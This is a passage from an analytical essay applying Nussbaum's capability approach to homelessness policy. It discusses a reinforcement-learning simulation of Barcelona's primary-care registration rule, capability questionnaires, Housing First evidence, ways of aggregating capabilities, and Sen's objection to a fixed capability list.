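| Conversion factors | Transition probabilities | A rule that only registered residents may see a doctor |
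| Capabilities | Possible actions | Being able to see a doctor |
| Missing capabilities | Impossible actions | Being unable to see one |
| Choice factors, such as needs and values | Rewards | Being in pain; valuing health; mistrusting officials |
| Functionings | Actions taken | Seeing the doctor |

A registered patient in this example can either see a doctor, which leads to better health and a reward of +10, or go without, which leads to worse health and a reward of −10. An unregistered patient values health just as much but can only go without. If the registered patient also goes without, both end up equally sick, but only the registered patient had an alternative. The model represents this difference, which the simulation of needs cannot do.

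Conversion factors do not have to be all or nothing. In the proposal's own version of the bicycle example, a law against cycling might reduce the probability of getting anywhere by bicycle to zero, while other obstacles might only lower it. The working model uses only the extreme values:

$$P(s, a, s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if state } s \text{ meets every requirement of action } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

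where $s'$ is the state that the action leads to. This treats a clinic that usually finds room for homeless patients the same as one that always does.

Lists of possible actions also differ from London and Heidari's set $Q_i$, which contains whole combinations of functionings. An agent may be able to meet a social worker or queue for a bed this hour, but not both, and a list that marks each action as possible doesn't show that the agent has to choose.

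### Scoring a capability

Aguilera, Curto and Osman (2025), in *Barriers to Healthcare*, put the proposal into practice with two of Nussbaum's capabilities, bodily health and affiliation. They describe the study as a proof of concept. At each time step $t$, the score of agent $i$ on a central capability is

$$C_i(t) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, a_{ik}(t)}{\sum_k |\alpha_k|},$$

where the sum covers the actions linked to that capability. The term $a_{ik}(t)$ is 1 if agent $i$ could take action $k$ at that moment and 0 if it could not. The weight $\alpha_k$ reflects how much the action matters for the capability, and may be negative if the action damages it.

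Two actions count towards affiliation: getting primary care, with a weight of 0.2, and engaging with social services, with a weight of 0.8. An unregistered agent with a social worker nearby can do only the second, so its affiliation score is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.8.$$

Bodily health depends only on primary care, with a weight of 1, so the same agent scores 0 on bodily health. Once it registers, it scores 1 on both. The scores stay the same if the agent decides not to see a doctor, as they should, because Nussbaum focuses on opportunities.

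The affiliation score is much less faithful to Nussbaum's list. She uses affiliation to mean living with others and being treated as their equal. Under this formula, an agent with a partner and many friends scores 0 if it is unregistered and has no social worker nearby, while an isolated agent beside a social worker scores 0.8. Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that engagement with social services is only a proxy and that the model needs more actions.

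The 0.8 also depends on weights that experts chose. With equal weights for the two actions, the unregistered agent would score 0.5. Aguilera and colleagues recognise that the weights could instead come from homeless people. Their earlier proposal cites interviews in which people in poverty gave affiliation and control over one's environment the same priority as bodily health and bodily integrity.

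### Simulating Barcelona's registration rule

In Barcelona, anyone can use emergency services, but only registered residents have access to primary care. People with a permanent address can register easily, while those without one must first meet social services several times, and many never complete the process. Their illnesses then often worsen until they need hospital care. Aguilera and colleagues worked with Salut Sense Llar, an organisation of doctors who treat homeless people, and the non-profit Arrels Fundació. Both want the city to make primary care available to everyone who is homeless.

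The agents choose between asking for primary care, going without it, engaging with social services and staying away from them. An agent earns a reward of 10 for obtaining care or engaging successfully. It loses 5 if it cannot do what it attempts or if it stays away from social services, and it loses 100 if its health gets so bad that it needs emergency treatment. An agent becomes registered after two meetings with a social worker.

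The agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which they repeat the same situation and gradually favour the actions that have brought the highest rewards. In the experiment, one registered and one unregistered agent, equally sick, each repeated the situation 300 times on a 6-by-6 grid. Both eventually found a way to recover. The registered agent needed two actions, both visits to a doctor, while the unregistered agent needed seven and took about 150 attempts to find the best sequence.

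At 30 euros a visit, primary care for the two agents cost 210 euros with the rule and would have cost 120 without it, because the rule meant the unregistered agent needed five visits instead of two. The difference of 90 euros leaves out the social workers' time, so the rule's full cost in this example would be higher. A hospital admission costs about 1,000 euros in the model, but neither agent needed one once it had learned what to do.

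Removing the rule would make primary care possible for the unregistered agent. Under the formula, the agent's bodily health score would immediately rise from 0 to 1 and its affiliation score by 0.2, even before it saw a doctor. These gains follow from how the scores are defined, so calculating them doesn't require a simulation. The simulation adds an estimate of how long the rule delays treatment and what effects the delay has.

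Those estimates depend heavily on how easily agents can find a social worker. Aguilera and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the rule, so they made the grid small enough that a social worker is always nearby and provided enough staff for both agents. They note that this is not always true in reality, and they expect costs to be significantly higher with more agents and limited resources, especially if some agents need a hospital. They plan to simulate at least 500 homeless people in a larger environment, where such shortages could affect what the agents do.

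Learning by repetition also makes the registration process look easier than it is. An agent that has been through an illness many times and found the best way out is not much like a sick person facing registration for the first time. Both agents are also designed to seek care and contact with social services. Aguilera and colleagues associate staying away with practical reason, but every agent loses 5 points for doing so. Modeling someone who avoids officials because of past abuse would require different rewards, which the researchers plan to add.

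The two agents are invented, and their only personal characteristics are their health and registration, so the model cannot show how many real people the rule keeps from seeing a doctor. Aguilera and colleagues plan to base future agents on the anonymised surveys that non-profits conduct every year. Records of how many meetings registration takes and how many people give up before the last one would test the model's assumptions more directly.

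## Measuring capabilities in people affected by a policy

GPT-4.1 and the experts on homelessness often chose different policies, and simulated people cannot show which choices were better. An evaluator would need to know what real people could do and be before and after a policy. The most direct way to find out is to ask them, and health economists and psychologists have written questionnaires for this purpose. Researchers have used one of these questionnaires in homeless services across Europe.

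### OxCAP-MH: sixteen questions for mental health patients

The Oxford Capabilities Questionnaire for Mental Health (OxCAP-MH) takes about five minutes to complete. Its questions derive from earlier ones that drew on Nussbaum's list. This table groups them by the capability whose wording in Nussbaum's list seems closest. The grouping is illustrative and does not come from the questionnaire's designers.

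| Central capability | Subjects of the questions |
|---|---|
| Bodily health | Whether health limits daily activities; suitable accommodation |
| Bodily integrity | Feeling safe near home; likelihood of assault |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Expressing personal views; artistic expression |
| Emotions | Losing sleep over worry; love, friendship and support |
| Practical reason | Self-determination |
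| Affiliation | Meeting friends and relatives; likelihood of discrimination; respecting and valuing people |
| Other species | Appreciating nature |
| Play | Social and recreational activities |
| Control over one's environment | Influencing local decisions; access to interesting activities or work |

An earlier version also covered life expectancy and home ownership. The designers removed both after a statistical analysis, so the final version has no question about the capability of life.

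Each answer earns 1 to 5 points, with 5 for the best situation, and every question counts equally. Totals run from 16 to 80, and the researcher converts them to a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{total} - 16}{64}.$$

Vergunst, Jenkinson and colleagues (2017), in *Psychometric validation of a multi-dimensional capability instrument for outcome measurement*, tested the questionnaire on 172 patients with psychosis. When 50 patients answered twice, a week apart, their scores agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Scores also correlated with patients' ratings of their own health (0.52). But the questionnaire seems to cover more than health. In *Measuring broader wellbeing in mental health services*, an Austrian test of the German version, many items formed a statistical group separate from a standard health questionnaire.

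Individual scores contain a good deal of random error. By Vergunst and colleagues' calculation, a patient's score has to change by about 9 points before the change is likely to be real, or by 18 points under a stricter test. Averages over many people are more precise. Suppose a city tried two of the Barcelona housing options and wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between them. With the standard deviation of 13.8 found among these patients, it would need

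$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 13.8^2}{5^2} \approx 120$$

people under each policy. The container-home option has only 92 homes.

Homeless people may also be hard to reach with such a questionnaire. The trial the patients came from included 35 who were homeless, but only 3 of them (9 per cent) had complete data, compared with 57 per cent of patients with somewhere to live.

### ICECAP-A: five questions for any adult

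*Development of a self-report measure of capability wellbeing for adults* (2011) presents ICECAP-A, a questionnaire with one question on each of five subjects. Al-Janabi, Flynn and Coast based it on interviews instead of a philosopher's list. They asked 36 adults in four parts of England what mattered in their lives, then interviewed 18 of them again to test the wording of the questions.

| Question | What it covers | Closest item on Nussbaum's list, according to the designers |
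|---|---|---|
| Feeling settled and secure | Continuity, and freedom from threat and uncertainty | No direct equivalent |
| Love, friendship and support | Closeness, belonging and people to call on | Emotions |
| Being independent | Looking after oneself, making decisions, privacy | Control over one's environment |
| Achievement and progress | Moving forward, reaching goals, recognition | No direct equivalent |
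| Enjoyment and pleasure | Anything from quiet pleasures to excitement | Play |

Each question has four possible answers, from 4 (full capability) to 1 (none). For independence, the answers range from being "completely independent" to being unable to be "at all independent". A person's answers form a profile such as 43241, which researchers can convert into a single score using weights derived from the British public's choices. There is no separate question about health because the designers treat it as an influence on all five subjects.

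Some words misled people in the second interviews. "Stability" made some think of mental instability, and a phrase beginning with "support" made them think of charity and the state. The designers replaced both. They acknowledge that finding interviewees through the electoral register left out some people on the margins of society. Someone sleeping rough might well have ranked a locked door, or a night without being moved on, above achievement and progress.

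Later, *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure* compared the answers of 418 British adults with their circumstances. Scores differed between health and socio-economic groups as the researchers had predicted, but not between people in more and less deprived areas. The scores matched people's sense of freedom slightly more closely than measures of health or happiness did.

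### Options that people have but do not take

Surveys mostly record what people do or how they feel, so they may not distinguish someone who has nobody to visit from someone who prefers to stay in. Some OxCAP-MH questions have this limitation too, such as the one about losing sleep over worry, which is an experience rather than an option open to the person.

The answers in the ICECAP-A questionnaire are worded to measure what people can do or have, rather than what they currently do or have. Each begins with a phrase such as "I am able to" or "I can have". Critics doubt that people know what they are capable of, and respondents might ignore the phrase and describe their present lives.

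Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, tested this by asking 943 people what they were able to do and what they actually did on each of the five subjects. The two answers were identical in 86 per cent of cases. Capability was higher in 12 per cent, and only 2 per cent had the illogical result of higher functioning. About a third of those who answered every question reported at least one gap. Gaps were most common for achievement (17 per cent) and least common for love, friendship and support (8 per cent).

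At least some people can therefore tell the two questions apart. The 86 per cent is harder to interpret. Most people may be living close to the limit of what they can do, or they may not have noticed the difference between the questions. People with degrees reported more gaps, which could mean that they had more options or read more carefully. Printing the two questions together may also have prompted respondents to look for a difference. The respondents were relatives of people who had had meningitis, and nearly half had degrees, so the percentages may not apply to people in a shelter.

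The survey also didn't ask people the reasons for their gaps. Some may have chosen to do less, while others may have been prevented by circumstances from doing more, and only the first group has a capability in Nussbaum's full sense. People in poor health reported gaps more often. Al-Janabi suggests that some of them were describing their own abilities, apart from their current situation. These would be internal capabilities rather than combined ones.

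In this survey, education made more difference to capabilities and health made more difference to functionings. A government might therefore spend more on schools if it wanted to raise capabilities, or more on hospitals if it wanted to raise functionings.

### When people stop reporting what they lack

People who have gone without something for years may stop noticing the lack, or stop mentioning it. Sen and Nussbaum treat this effect, called adaptation, as a reason not to judge policies by how satisfied people are, but it can also distort reported capabilities. A man who has slept in dormitories for ten years may describe a dormitory bed as suitable accommodation. Adaptation can also make a good policy look harmful. If residents help write a shelter's rules and realise for the first time how little say they used to have, their scores for self-determination could fall.

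The OxCAP-MH results are compatible with adaptation but don't demonstrate it. The patients had been ill for 13 years on average and only two had regular paid jobs, yet 42 per cent called their accommodation "very suitable" and 43 per cent felt "very safe" walking alone near home. Their scores barely correlated with an index of employment, housing and social contacts (0.12, not statistically significant). Vergunst and colleagues had predicted a weak correlation, reasoning that a person's circumstances differ from what that person feels free to do. A simpler explanation is that most of the patients were out of work and living independently, so the index could not vary enough to correlate strongly with anything.

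Some people notice what they are missing. Al-Janabi suggests that people in poor health and those caring for a relative reported more gaps because they remembered doing more. But someone who has never had their own home has no such memory to compare with.

In ICECAP-A, the best answer for love and enjoyment is "a lot". Its designers rejected "all that I want" because it would measure preferences, and a person who had learned to want little could choose it. But what counts as a lot still depends on what a person is used to. An evaluator can check for this by recording facts alongside each opinion, such as whether the person holds a lease, has a key, or knows somebody to ring at night.

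### Homeless people under different programmes

The best evidence on homelessness compares Housing First with "staircase" programmes. Staircase programmes move people from the street to a shelter and then to temporary housing as they show they are ready, often by giving up drink or accepting treatment. According to *Housing first for middle aged and older women*, between 40 and 60 per cent of people in American staircase programmes left or were ejected while still homeless.

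Greenwood and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 245 people in Housing First and 320 in staircase services in eight European countries. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far their programme had enabled them to do things such as feel safe where they lived. The Housing First group averaged 3.95 and the staircase group 3.32, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social research. The researchers call what they measured "achieved capabilities" and say these are functionings, so they accept the limitation that the designers of ICECAP-A try to avoid.

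Nobody assigned these people to programmes at random, and the way the researchers recruited them may favour Housing First. People who succeed in a staircase service move out, so the survey misses them, while Housing First continues to support people after they have a home. The study followed people for about a year, and 68 per cent completed a second questionnaire. After adjustment for earlier scores, Housing First was associated with better personal recovery through capabilities, but the effect was only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Participants may have gained most of the benefit before the first questionnaire.

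The overall average also does not show which capabilities improved. The researchers started with 54 statements and kept 21 after statistical analysis. They kept none of the statements on bodily health, play or control over one's environment. They kept only two of the five on practical reason and dropped the one closest to Nussbaum's meaning, which was about making plans for the future.

**Affiliation.** *Distal supports, capabilities, and growth-focused recovery* (Greenwood, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2024) used data on 445 people from the same European project to examine whether staff and customers in places such as the local shop, pharmacy and café recognised the participants, knew their names and would help them in need. The Housing First group averaged 2.41 out of 5 and the staircase group 2.02, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. These everyday contacts and a sense of belonging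 statistically mediated the link between Housing First and higher capabilities. This fits the idea that a home helps mainly when people become known in the neighbourhood. Causation could also run the other way, since confident people may find it easier to get to know local staff and customers.

Other evidence on affiliation is mixed. In *Homeless adults’ recovery experiences in housing first and traditional services programs*, which covered seven European countries, people in Housing First reported more community integration. But the paper also summarises a 2020 review by Marshall and colleagues, which found five studies of whether Housing First improves integration. None found an improvement in physical integration, and two had mixed results for social integration. Of the three that measured psychological integration, or a sense of belonging, only one found a gain, among people with moderate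 needs in flats scattered across ordinary neighbourhoods.

Evidence on **practical reason** comes mainly from interviews. For *Home as a Base for a Well-Lived Life*, O'Shaughnessy, Manning and colleagues (2020) interviewed 37 people in Housing First and 40 in staircase services, with questions organised by Nussbaum's capabilities. The interviewers asked people what they chose to do and what they would like to do but could not, which reveals missing options better than a tick-box question. People in staircase services could look after their bodily health and integrity, but their situation restricted the more complex capabilities. Those in Housing First described home as a base for a wide range of activities. The researchers selected people who could manage a long interview, so the results may not hold for those with more chaotic lives.

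None of these studies can show what housing does by itself, because Housing First combines a home with intensive support and gives residents a say over both. Greenwood and colleagues report that, in earlier work, greater choice and better housing each helped explain the higher capability scores. Giving people a flat they did not choose, without support, might do much less for their practical reason or affiliation.

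The interviews give some support to the experts who disagreed with GPT-4.1, because staircase services protected the capabilities the model favoured (bodily health and bodily integrity) but still left people unable to do much else. The interviews did not compare any of the policies in the homelessness benchmark, though.

### Twelve people looking for health advice

Chatbots can affect capabilities directly when people ask them for advice. In *CARE*, Zhong and colleagues studied this with 12 participants aged 18 to 62. Each researched one question about reproductive health, such as whether birth control causes depression, using three tools: Google Search, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, an older kind of chatbot that gives fixed answers to keywords. Participants had up to ten minutes with each tool and then discussed it. The researchers coded the transcripts for effects on Nussbaum's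 capabilities.

The same feature often helped in one way and hindered in another. Google's list of separate sources gave one woman the most control over what she took in, but she complained of the effort of reading thousands of words on each page. Two participants asked the chatbot Layla's Got You about the strings of a contraceptive coil and were told to see a doctor. One trusted the chatbot more for this advice, but the other said that in an urgent situation she would ignore it and try another site.

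Zhong and colleagues also contrast two people who asked ChatGPT about depression. One trusted it because it sounded confident, and the other wanted to check its sources. The two received different responses, although Zhong and colleagues describe a single response with opposite effects on practical reason. The sceptical participant had asked for statistics and received links to studies, so the contrast may be due as much to the prompt as to the person.

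Asking users shows how conversion factors, such as quick access to a clinic, determine whether advice to see a doctor is useful to them. Labelling the text could not have revealed this, because a coder would probably have filed the advice under bodily health regardless of who was going to read it. Researchers could study homelessness policies in the same way, reporting separate results for couples, dog owners and people without identity papers, because the same shelter may offer these groups very different opportunities.

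A sample of twelve people can show that an effect exists but not how common it is. If 3 out of 12 users found a feature unhelpful, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent. Only three participants researched each question and only one was non-binary, so the study cannot separate the effect of gender or profession from temperament. The participants were also highly educated. Sessions lasted about an hour, and the study did not check later whether anyone had obtained treatment or made a different decision.

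## Weighing capabilities against each other

An evaluator who knew exactly how each policy would affect people's capabilities would still have to choose between more health and more affiliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* treats this problem, known as aggregation, as separate from deciding which capabilities matter. Philosophers and economists have proposed several solutions, which can lead to different decisions from the same facts.

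### Three policies and three winners

In this invented example, a city can house the same 100 people in one of three ways. Policy A gives them private rooms beside a clinic on the edge of the city, where they know nobody. Policy B gives them shared houses in their old neighbourhoods, with basic medical care. Policy C gives them flats a bus ride from those neighbourhoods, with a visiting nurse. Each capability is scored out of 10, and all residents under the same policy have the same scores. The threshold for each capability is 5, and Nussbaum would say that a person who falls below it is wronged.

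| Policy | Bodily health | Practical reason | Affiliation | Sum | Geometric mean | Scores below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 4.93 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5.00 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 5.52 | 1 |

Policy A has the highest sum, Policy C has the highest geometric mean, and only Policy B leaves nobody below a threshold. A model and an expert could therefore agree on every score in the table and still recommend different policies.

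### Adding and multiplying

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the importance of the capability and adds up the results. With equal weights, A wins. A scores three points higher than C on health and two points lower on affiliation, so it stays ahead of C as long as affiliation has less than 1.5 times the weight of health. B wins only if the weight of affiliation is greater than the weight of practical reason plus twice the weight of health, which requires affiliation to have more than half of the total weight.

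The method is easy to check because anyone can see the weights and dispute them. But weighting also lets a surplus of one capability make up for a lack of another, which Nussbaum rejects. With equal weights, A would still beat B by 16 points to 15 even if A's residents had no affiliation at all.

The geometric mean makes such compensation harder. For three capabilities, it is the cube root of the scores multiplied together:

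$$G = \sqrt[3]{s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3}.$$

A geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so raising affiliation from 2 to 4 is worth as much as raising health from 5 to 10. Moving from C to A would increase health by 43 per cent but halve affiliation, so A scores lower. The United Nations Development Programme has used a geometric mean in its Human Development Index since 2010, and *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses one to penalise AI models that do badly in any dimension.

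A high score can still compensate for a low one. If A's score for practical reason rose from 6 to 9, A would overtake C even though its residents would be as isolated as before. The result can also depend on where the scale starts. If the evaluator used a scale from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10, adding 1 to every score, A would overtake B even though nothing about the residents had changed. This matters in practice because questionnaires start their scales at different numbers.

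### Counting shortfalls

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a widely used method that counts deprivations. The analyst sets a minimum for each dimension of life and records which minimums each person falls below. The analyst also chooses how many deprivations make someone poor. The main measure is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of dimensions in which poor people are deprived. If 40 out of 100 people are poor and they are deprived in half the dimensions on average, the measure is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The measure falls when a poor person escapes one deprivation, even if that person remains poor.

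This method fits Nussbaum's theory better than a sum does, because a surplus in one capability never cancels a shortfall in another. It also requires less precise data, since the analyst only needs to know whether each person is above or below the threshold. But the choice of threshold can decide the outcome. If the threshold in the example were 6 instead of 5, B would fall short on all three capabilities while A and C would still fall short on only one, so B would go from the best policy to the worst. Nussbaum leaves the exact level to each nation, and questionnaires measure individuals with considerable error, so a one-point difference is an unreliable basis for a decision.

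The scores also depend on the cut-off for poverty. If one shortfall makes a resident poor, A and C both score 0.33 and B scores 0. If it takes two, all three policies score 0, so the method cannot distinguish them.

In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) object to any policy of simply getting as many people as possible over as many thresholds as possible. Such a policy rewards a government for lifting someone from just below a line to just above it, even when the same money could do far more for people who are much worse off but would remain below the line. It also treats all thresholds as equally important, and they doubt that falling short on the capability to live with other species is as serious as falling short on bodily health.

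A government could also give credit for progress towards a threshold, and some versions of Alkire and Foster's measure account for how far below the threshold people are. This would separate A, whose residents are three points short on affiliation, from C, whose residents are one point short. But as Wolff and de-Shalit point out, someone would then have to decide how much progress on one capability is worth compared with progress on another, which is the problem that thresholds were supposed to avoid.

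### Leaving some options unranked

Sen accepts that a ranking may be incomplete. One option clearly beats another if it is at least as good for every capability and better for at least one. A policy that scored 4, 5 and 2 would lose to all three of the city's options by this standard. But A, B and C are each better than each of the others for at least one capability, so the standard leaves them unranked.

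People can sometimes narrow the choice without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose everyone in the city accepts that health deserves some weight and that affiliation deserves no more than half of the total. C then beats B under every set of weights that meets these conditions, so the city can drop B. A and C remain unranked because some of these sets favour A and others favour C.

Wolff and de-Shalit have some sympathy with the view that different capabilities cannot be compared, but they call it a "philosophical indulgence" outside academic discussion. A doctor deciding which patient to see next can concentrate on health, but a treasury has to divide its budget between health, housing and everything else. If theorists offer no guidance, lobbyists will have more influence over the result. A charity that must recommend one use for 24 million euros faces the same problem as the treasury.

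Their solution is to collect many different weightings, partly through public consultation, and see which conclusions hold under most of them. They compare an unemployed person who has poor health, insecure shelter and few friends with a city trader who does well in everything except play. Only someone who gave play enormous weight would consider the trader worse off, so the judgement that the unemployed person is worse off is robust.

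The choice between A, B and C depends on the weights. If every combination of weights were equally likely, A would rank first 60 per cent of the time, C 23 per cent and B 17 per cent. Wolff and de-Shalit designed their procedure to identify the groups at the bottom of society, for which a rough ranking is enough. Choosing one policy from several that each do some good is harder, and the choice will often depend on whose weights the evaluator uses.

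### When every option wrongs somebody

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) separates the "obvious question" of what to do in a hard choice from the "tragic question" of whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the obvious question, but it tends to hide the tragic one by making it seem that no question remains once the best option is known.

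In the example, B involves no wrongdoing of this kind because it brings everyone up to every threshold. *Nussbaum* (Stein, 2009), a utilitarian critique of Nussbaum's theory, quotes her view that when only some options violate a basic entitlement, there is "an extremely strong case for striking the tragedy-bearing alternatives off the list". The city should therefore reject A and C, despite their higher totals.

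Suppose the owners of the shared houses withdraw, so B is no longer available. Both remaining policies leave the residents short of affiliation. The city still has to pick one, since leaving people on the street would be worse, but on Nussbaum's account it wrongs the residents whichever it picks. Their excellent health under A would not cancel their claim to affiliation. Nussbaum thinks acknowledging this wrong is valuable because it prompts people to ask how they could prevent such choices. If the city picks C, recognising the unmet claim gives it a reason to keep looking for homes nearer the residents' friends after they move in. It would have no reason to do so if it regarded C as simply the best option.

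Stein objects that Nussbaum gives no rule for choosing between options like A and C. Nussbaum wrote that when a nation cannot secure all the capabilities, what it should do next is a "purely practical question" and no longer one of justice. She associated this situation with desperate circumstances, but Stein replies that every country is in it, because some people will always die young however much a country spends. More money could still nearly always prolong a few lives slightly or fund another medical trial. If needs below the threshold have absolute priority over everything above it, the capability of life alone could absorb a country's entire budget.

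The objection shows that thresholds alone cannot settle a budget, but it does not refute Nussbaum's claim that people left below a threshold are still owed something even after the city has made the best available choice.

### Should life and health come first?

GPT-4.1 chose policies that protect life and the body more often than the experts on homelessness did. The main argument for this priority is that people must be alive to have any other capability. Death is also irreversible, while a lonely person may make friends later. If a cold spell is likely to kill people this week, a city should open dormitories before it sets up a residents' council.

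This is an argument from urgency, which differs from importance. Aguilera and colleagues distinguish the two in their design for simulated homeless people, where an action's urgency depends on needs and its importance depends on values. Someone may urgently need shelter but still avoid social services because of a long-term concern with security.

Urgency is also a weaker reason to favor health in general than to prevent deaths. All three policies in the example meet the health threshold. If that threshold is high enough to keep people out of danger, A's three extra points of health over C don't save any lives, and a judge who prefers A needs another reason.

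Taken as a strict rule, "life first" would have absurd results, because even a minute reduction in the risk of death would outweigh any gain in the other nine capabilities. The rule doesn't determine whose life comes first, either. Stein imagines four people who will all die early without help, when there are resources for only one of three interventions:

- One person would die 40 years early and could gain 20 years.
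- Another would die 50 years early and could gain 5.
- Two others would each die 2 years early and could both reach a normal lifespan.

People who all put life first can still disagree about whom to help. Someone who wants to save the most years will help the first person, someone who gives priority to the worst off will help the second, and someone who counts thresholds will help the pair.

One argument against ranking the capabilities in a fixed order is Nussbaum's view that a society owes people each of the ten, so good health does not excuse it from providing the rest. People in poverty also sometimes put other needs ahead of bodily ones. Wolff and de-Shalit cite research by Deepa Narayan and colleagues in which poor people made considerable sacrifices to keep their social ties.

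Help that only keeps people alive can humiliate them. A shelter might search its residents every evening, forbid visitors and send everyone out at dawn. It would protect their health but deny them the self-respect that Nussbaum includes under affiliation. Some people would probably sleep outside to avoid such treatment, which would damage their health as well.

A model therefore has good reason to favour health when lives are in immediate danger. But this does not justify choosing A over C, which would halve affiliation to improve health that is already adequate. Capability labels cannot distinguish these two kinds of choice, because both would count towards bodily health.

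### Affiliation as a route to health

So far the example has treated the scores as independent, but one capability can affect another. Wolff and de-Shalit describe fertile functionings, which lead to other functionings, and corrosive disadvantages, which lead to other disadvantages. A later article, *On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff, 2013), gives homelessness as an example of a corrosive disadvantage and recommends that governments prioritize preventing corrosive disadvantages and building up fertile functionings.

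Removing a corrosive disadvantage does not always undo its effects. Constant fear of assault can damage most parts of a person's life, but safety alone may bring few further benefits. A person who became addicted to drugs because of abuse at home may remain addicted after the abuse stops. Someone who has lived on the street may therefore need a home, but a home may not be enough to restore their health or friendships.

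Wolff and de-Shalit consider affiliation one of the most fertile functionings. Their interviewees in Israel and Britain included social workers, volunteers and people who had been homeless or unemployed, and many said a sense of belonging helped people cope with other problems. They also cite an Israeli study that followed people who were 70 in 1990. By 2002, 61 per cent of those who had felt lonely at the start had died, compared with 29 per cent of those who had not.

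The Israeli figures do not prove that loneliness shortens lives, since illness may make people lonelier by keeping them at home. Eric Klinenberg's study of the 1995 Chicago heat wave, in which 739 people died, suggests how company might protect health. According to Wolff and de-Shalit, the study found that many isolated elderly people were too afraid of crime to open their windows or leave home. In other, equally poor neighbourhoods, regular visitors and safe, air-conditioned places to go helped people survive.

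In their 2007 book, de-Shalit and Wolff wrote of "strong evidence" that affiliation is fertile, but in 2013 they wrote only that they had "speculated" that it would be. The more cautious wording seems right for homelessness policy, because none of this evidence compares the health of people housed near their friends with that of similar people housed far away.

The size of the effect could determine which policy is best even for someone who cares only about health. Suppose that each year a resident's health $h$ changes in proportion to how far their affiliation $a$ is from the threshold of 5:

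$$h_{\text{next year}} = h_{\text{this year}} + k\,(a - 5).$$

This formula is invented, and $k$ is the strength of the effect. The table gives health after four years if affiliation stays the same.

| Policy | Health at the start | After four years, $k = 0.1$ | After four years, $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 6.6 | 5 |

A still gives the residents the best health if the effect is weak, but if the effect is strong, it leaves them with the worst health, below the threshold. When a model recommends A and an expert recommends C, the two recommendations may therefore share the goal of keeping people healthy but be based on different values of $k$. Researchers could try to settle which value is right by following people after they are housed.

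Better evidence would not end every disagreement. Even if affiliation had no effect on health, the residents under A would still be isolated, and Nussbaum would still say the city had wronged them.

### What a single top choice hides

Neither the top-choice task nor the ranking task in the homelessness benchmark lets a judge leave two options unranked. Suppose a model and an expert both believe that A and C are better than the alternatives but that neither is better than the other. If each picks one arbitrarily, they will disagree half the time even though their values are identical. Judges with different values can also agree. For example, a judge who adds up the scores and a judge who always puts health first will both choose A.

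Evaluators could let judges declare a tie. They could also ask each judge whether any option would bring everyone up to every threshold, and then which option the judge would adopt anyway. A model that answered both questions could recommend C while making clear that residents would still lack something they are owed under it.

An evaluator could find out how a judge weighs capabilities by supplying the scores, so that differences in forecasting don't affect the answer, and then changing one number at a time. Suppose a model chooses B from the original three policies. If the evaluator lowers the threshold from 5 to 4, C no longer has a shortfall, and it scores higher than B on both health and practical reason. A model that chose B to avoid shortfalls would now have good reason to switch to C, while one that gives affiliation most of the weight should stay with B.

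## Deciding what belongs on the list

A capability that is missing from the list has no effect on the evaluation, however the evaluator weighs the others. Le Coz and colleagues took their ten capabilities from Nussbaum. Sen, who founded the capability approach, thinks theorists should not fix one list for every purpose, while Nussbaum thinks the approach can do little for justice without a list.

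The choice of list can change what a capability profile appears to show. Suppose a model's 40 top choices include 7 labelled life, 8 labelled bodily health and 9 labelled affiliation, and no other label appears more than 5 times. With Nussbaum's list, affiliation is the most common label. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns drew up a list for studying gender inequality that treats life and physical health as one item. With her list, that combined item would be the most common, with 15 choices, even though the model had chosen the same policies.

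### Sen's objection to a fixed list

Sen has drawn up lists himself. From 1989 he helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq develop the Human Development Index, which uses a very short list of capabilities that they could measure with available statistics. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) calls Nussbaum's list "extremely useful" as a statement of minimal rights. He objects, however, to "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities" that theorists choose without public discussion. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) compares such a list to a mausoleum.

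Leaving a capability off a final list gives it zero weight in every evaluation. Sen considers this dogmatic because purposes, social conditions and people's understanding change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling, without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made communication an important capability for all Indians. Feminist economists have also drawn attention to freedoms that people once overlooked, such as the freedom to refuse a traditional family role.

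Something similar may have happened with homelessness. A person without a home may now need a charged phone to find out which shelter has a bed or to hear back from a landlord. Nussbaum's list has no item for phone access, though a coder could file it under affiliation or control over one's environment.

Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, reports Sen's view that the people a policy will affect, rather than theorists, should decide which capabilities count in judging it. She connects this view with his work in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. For the container homes in Barcelona, the people affected would include the future residents and the neighbours who might lose their gardens. Sen's principle doesn't determine how much say each group should have.

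Sen adds that no list of capabilities, whoever writes it, can cover the fairness of a process. Women tend to live longer than men who receive the same care. A government that aimed only to equalize the capability to live long might therefore give men more medical attention than women with the same illness, which would be unfair. The same problem arises in housing. Suppose two cities each have 50 flats for 500 equally needy applicants. One city draws lots, while housing officers in the other pick their own relatives. Fifty people gain a home in each city, so the capability labels would be identical.

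### Nussbaum's reply

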